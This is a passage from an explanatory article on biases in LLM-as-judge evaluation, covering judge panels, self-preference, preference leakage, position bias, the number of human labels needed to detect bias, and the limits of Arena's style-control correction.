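| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |

Giving more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. More judges wouldn't have helped much either, since five provided 90% of the independent information that nine did. On MNLI, when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

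This doesn't mean that an evaluator should always prefer a single judge. The best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and Qwen3-32B on MNLI, and identifying them required the correct answers. The errors also weren't self-preference, because none of the judges had written the texts. A panel can counter a bias that only one member has and still fail when most members are biased toward the same kind of response.

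Methods that use a panel's consensus to correct its members have the same weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the panel's average. One of its inputs was how closely each response resembled the judge's own answer to the question. On a separate set of 100 prompts with human labels, the judges' average correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long responses, the method may reinforce it.

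### Other safeguards for evaluators

The most direct safeguard is to use judges from outside the candidates' model families. Excluding only the model that wrote a response isn't enough, since the medical results suggest that other models in the same family can be almost as biased. A judge from another developer can also be biased if the candidate was trained on that judge's output, a problem known as preference leakage.

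When a benchmark covers all the leading developers, suitable judges unrelated to the tested models may be hard to find, because the remaining models are often weaker. An evaluator could instead use a large panel and, for each comparison, leave out any judge related to the models being compared. The judges would then differ between comparisons, so the analysis would need to account for how strict each judge is.

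Asking for a verdict in both orders shows whether the judge is responding to the text or to its position. Suppose a judge has a real preference but chooses the response it prefers with probability $p$, independently each time. It will contradict itself with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is never more than 50%. In the test by Awuni and colleagues, the Yi judge contradicted itself on 53.4% of pairs and the Gemma judge on 78.8%, so random inconsistency can't be the whole explanation. A judge that ignored the text and chose the first response 88% of the time would contradict itself about as often as Gemma did.

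Newer judges may have less position bias, but the evidence is limited. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost none in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The test used pairs of identical responses and allowed ties, so it didn't measure how order affects a choice between different responses. Soumik also had judges compare each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. This increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes by 4.7 percentage points.

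Human labels can show whether a judge is reliable in general. To measure self-preference, an evaluator also has to check whether the judge's errors favour its own responses more than those of other models. Ng and colleagues had three people score 200 complaint dialogues, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.79 to 0.83, about as strongly as the annotators' scores correlated with each other. A judge could reach those figures and still score its own dialogues slightly too high.

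This check needs a large sample. If people and the judge disagree on a quarter of the comparisons, the standard error of the judge's net bias is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labelled comparisons. Detecting a bias of 5 percentage points at two standard errors would take about 400 labels, and detecting one of 2 points would take about 2,500. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that when an LLM judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

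Evaluators should also publish the exact judge model, the prompt and each judge's results, so readers can see whether a judge is related to a candidate model and whether a ranking depends on one judge's vote. Awuni and colleagues also recommend recording the likelihood each judge assigns to the responses. Much higher likelihoods for responses from the judge's own model family would be a warning sign, but not proof of bias.

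### What style control corrects

Leaderboards based on human votes have no LLM judge to favour itself, but voters may still prefer long or heavily formatted responses. Arena offers a correction called style control, which adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z$ measures a feature of its response, such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold sections, and $\gamma$ is how much that feature influences voters. The leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$, which estimates how they would compare if their responses had the same length and formatting.

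Suppose model A always uses lists, model B never does, and A wins 60% of their comparisons. A's lead is 0.41 in log-odds. If we estimate from votes on other models that using a list adds 0.30, A's lead after adjusting for lists is 0.11, which is a win rate of about 53%.

The correction can remove credit that an answer deserves, because a list sometimes makes an answer clearer and a longer answer may contain more useful information. It can also leave some style bias in place, because it covers only the features that someone has chosen to count, and not word choice or tone. Sun and colleagues found that the words alone are usually enough to identify a model.

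A correction based on human votes also may not suit an LLM judge. Soumik gave five judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. An evaluator would therefore need to estimate $\gamma$ separately for each judge.

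Style control can't detect a preference for a habit that one model always has and no other model shares. If Claude alone opens every answer in a certain way, the votes include no Claude answers without that opening and no other model's answers with it. The regression will therefore count any benefit from the opening as part of Claude's strength. Separating the two would require new comparisons, with the opening removed from some of Claude's answers or added to another model's.
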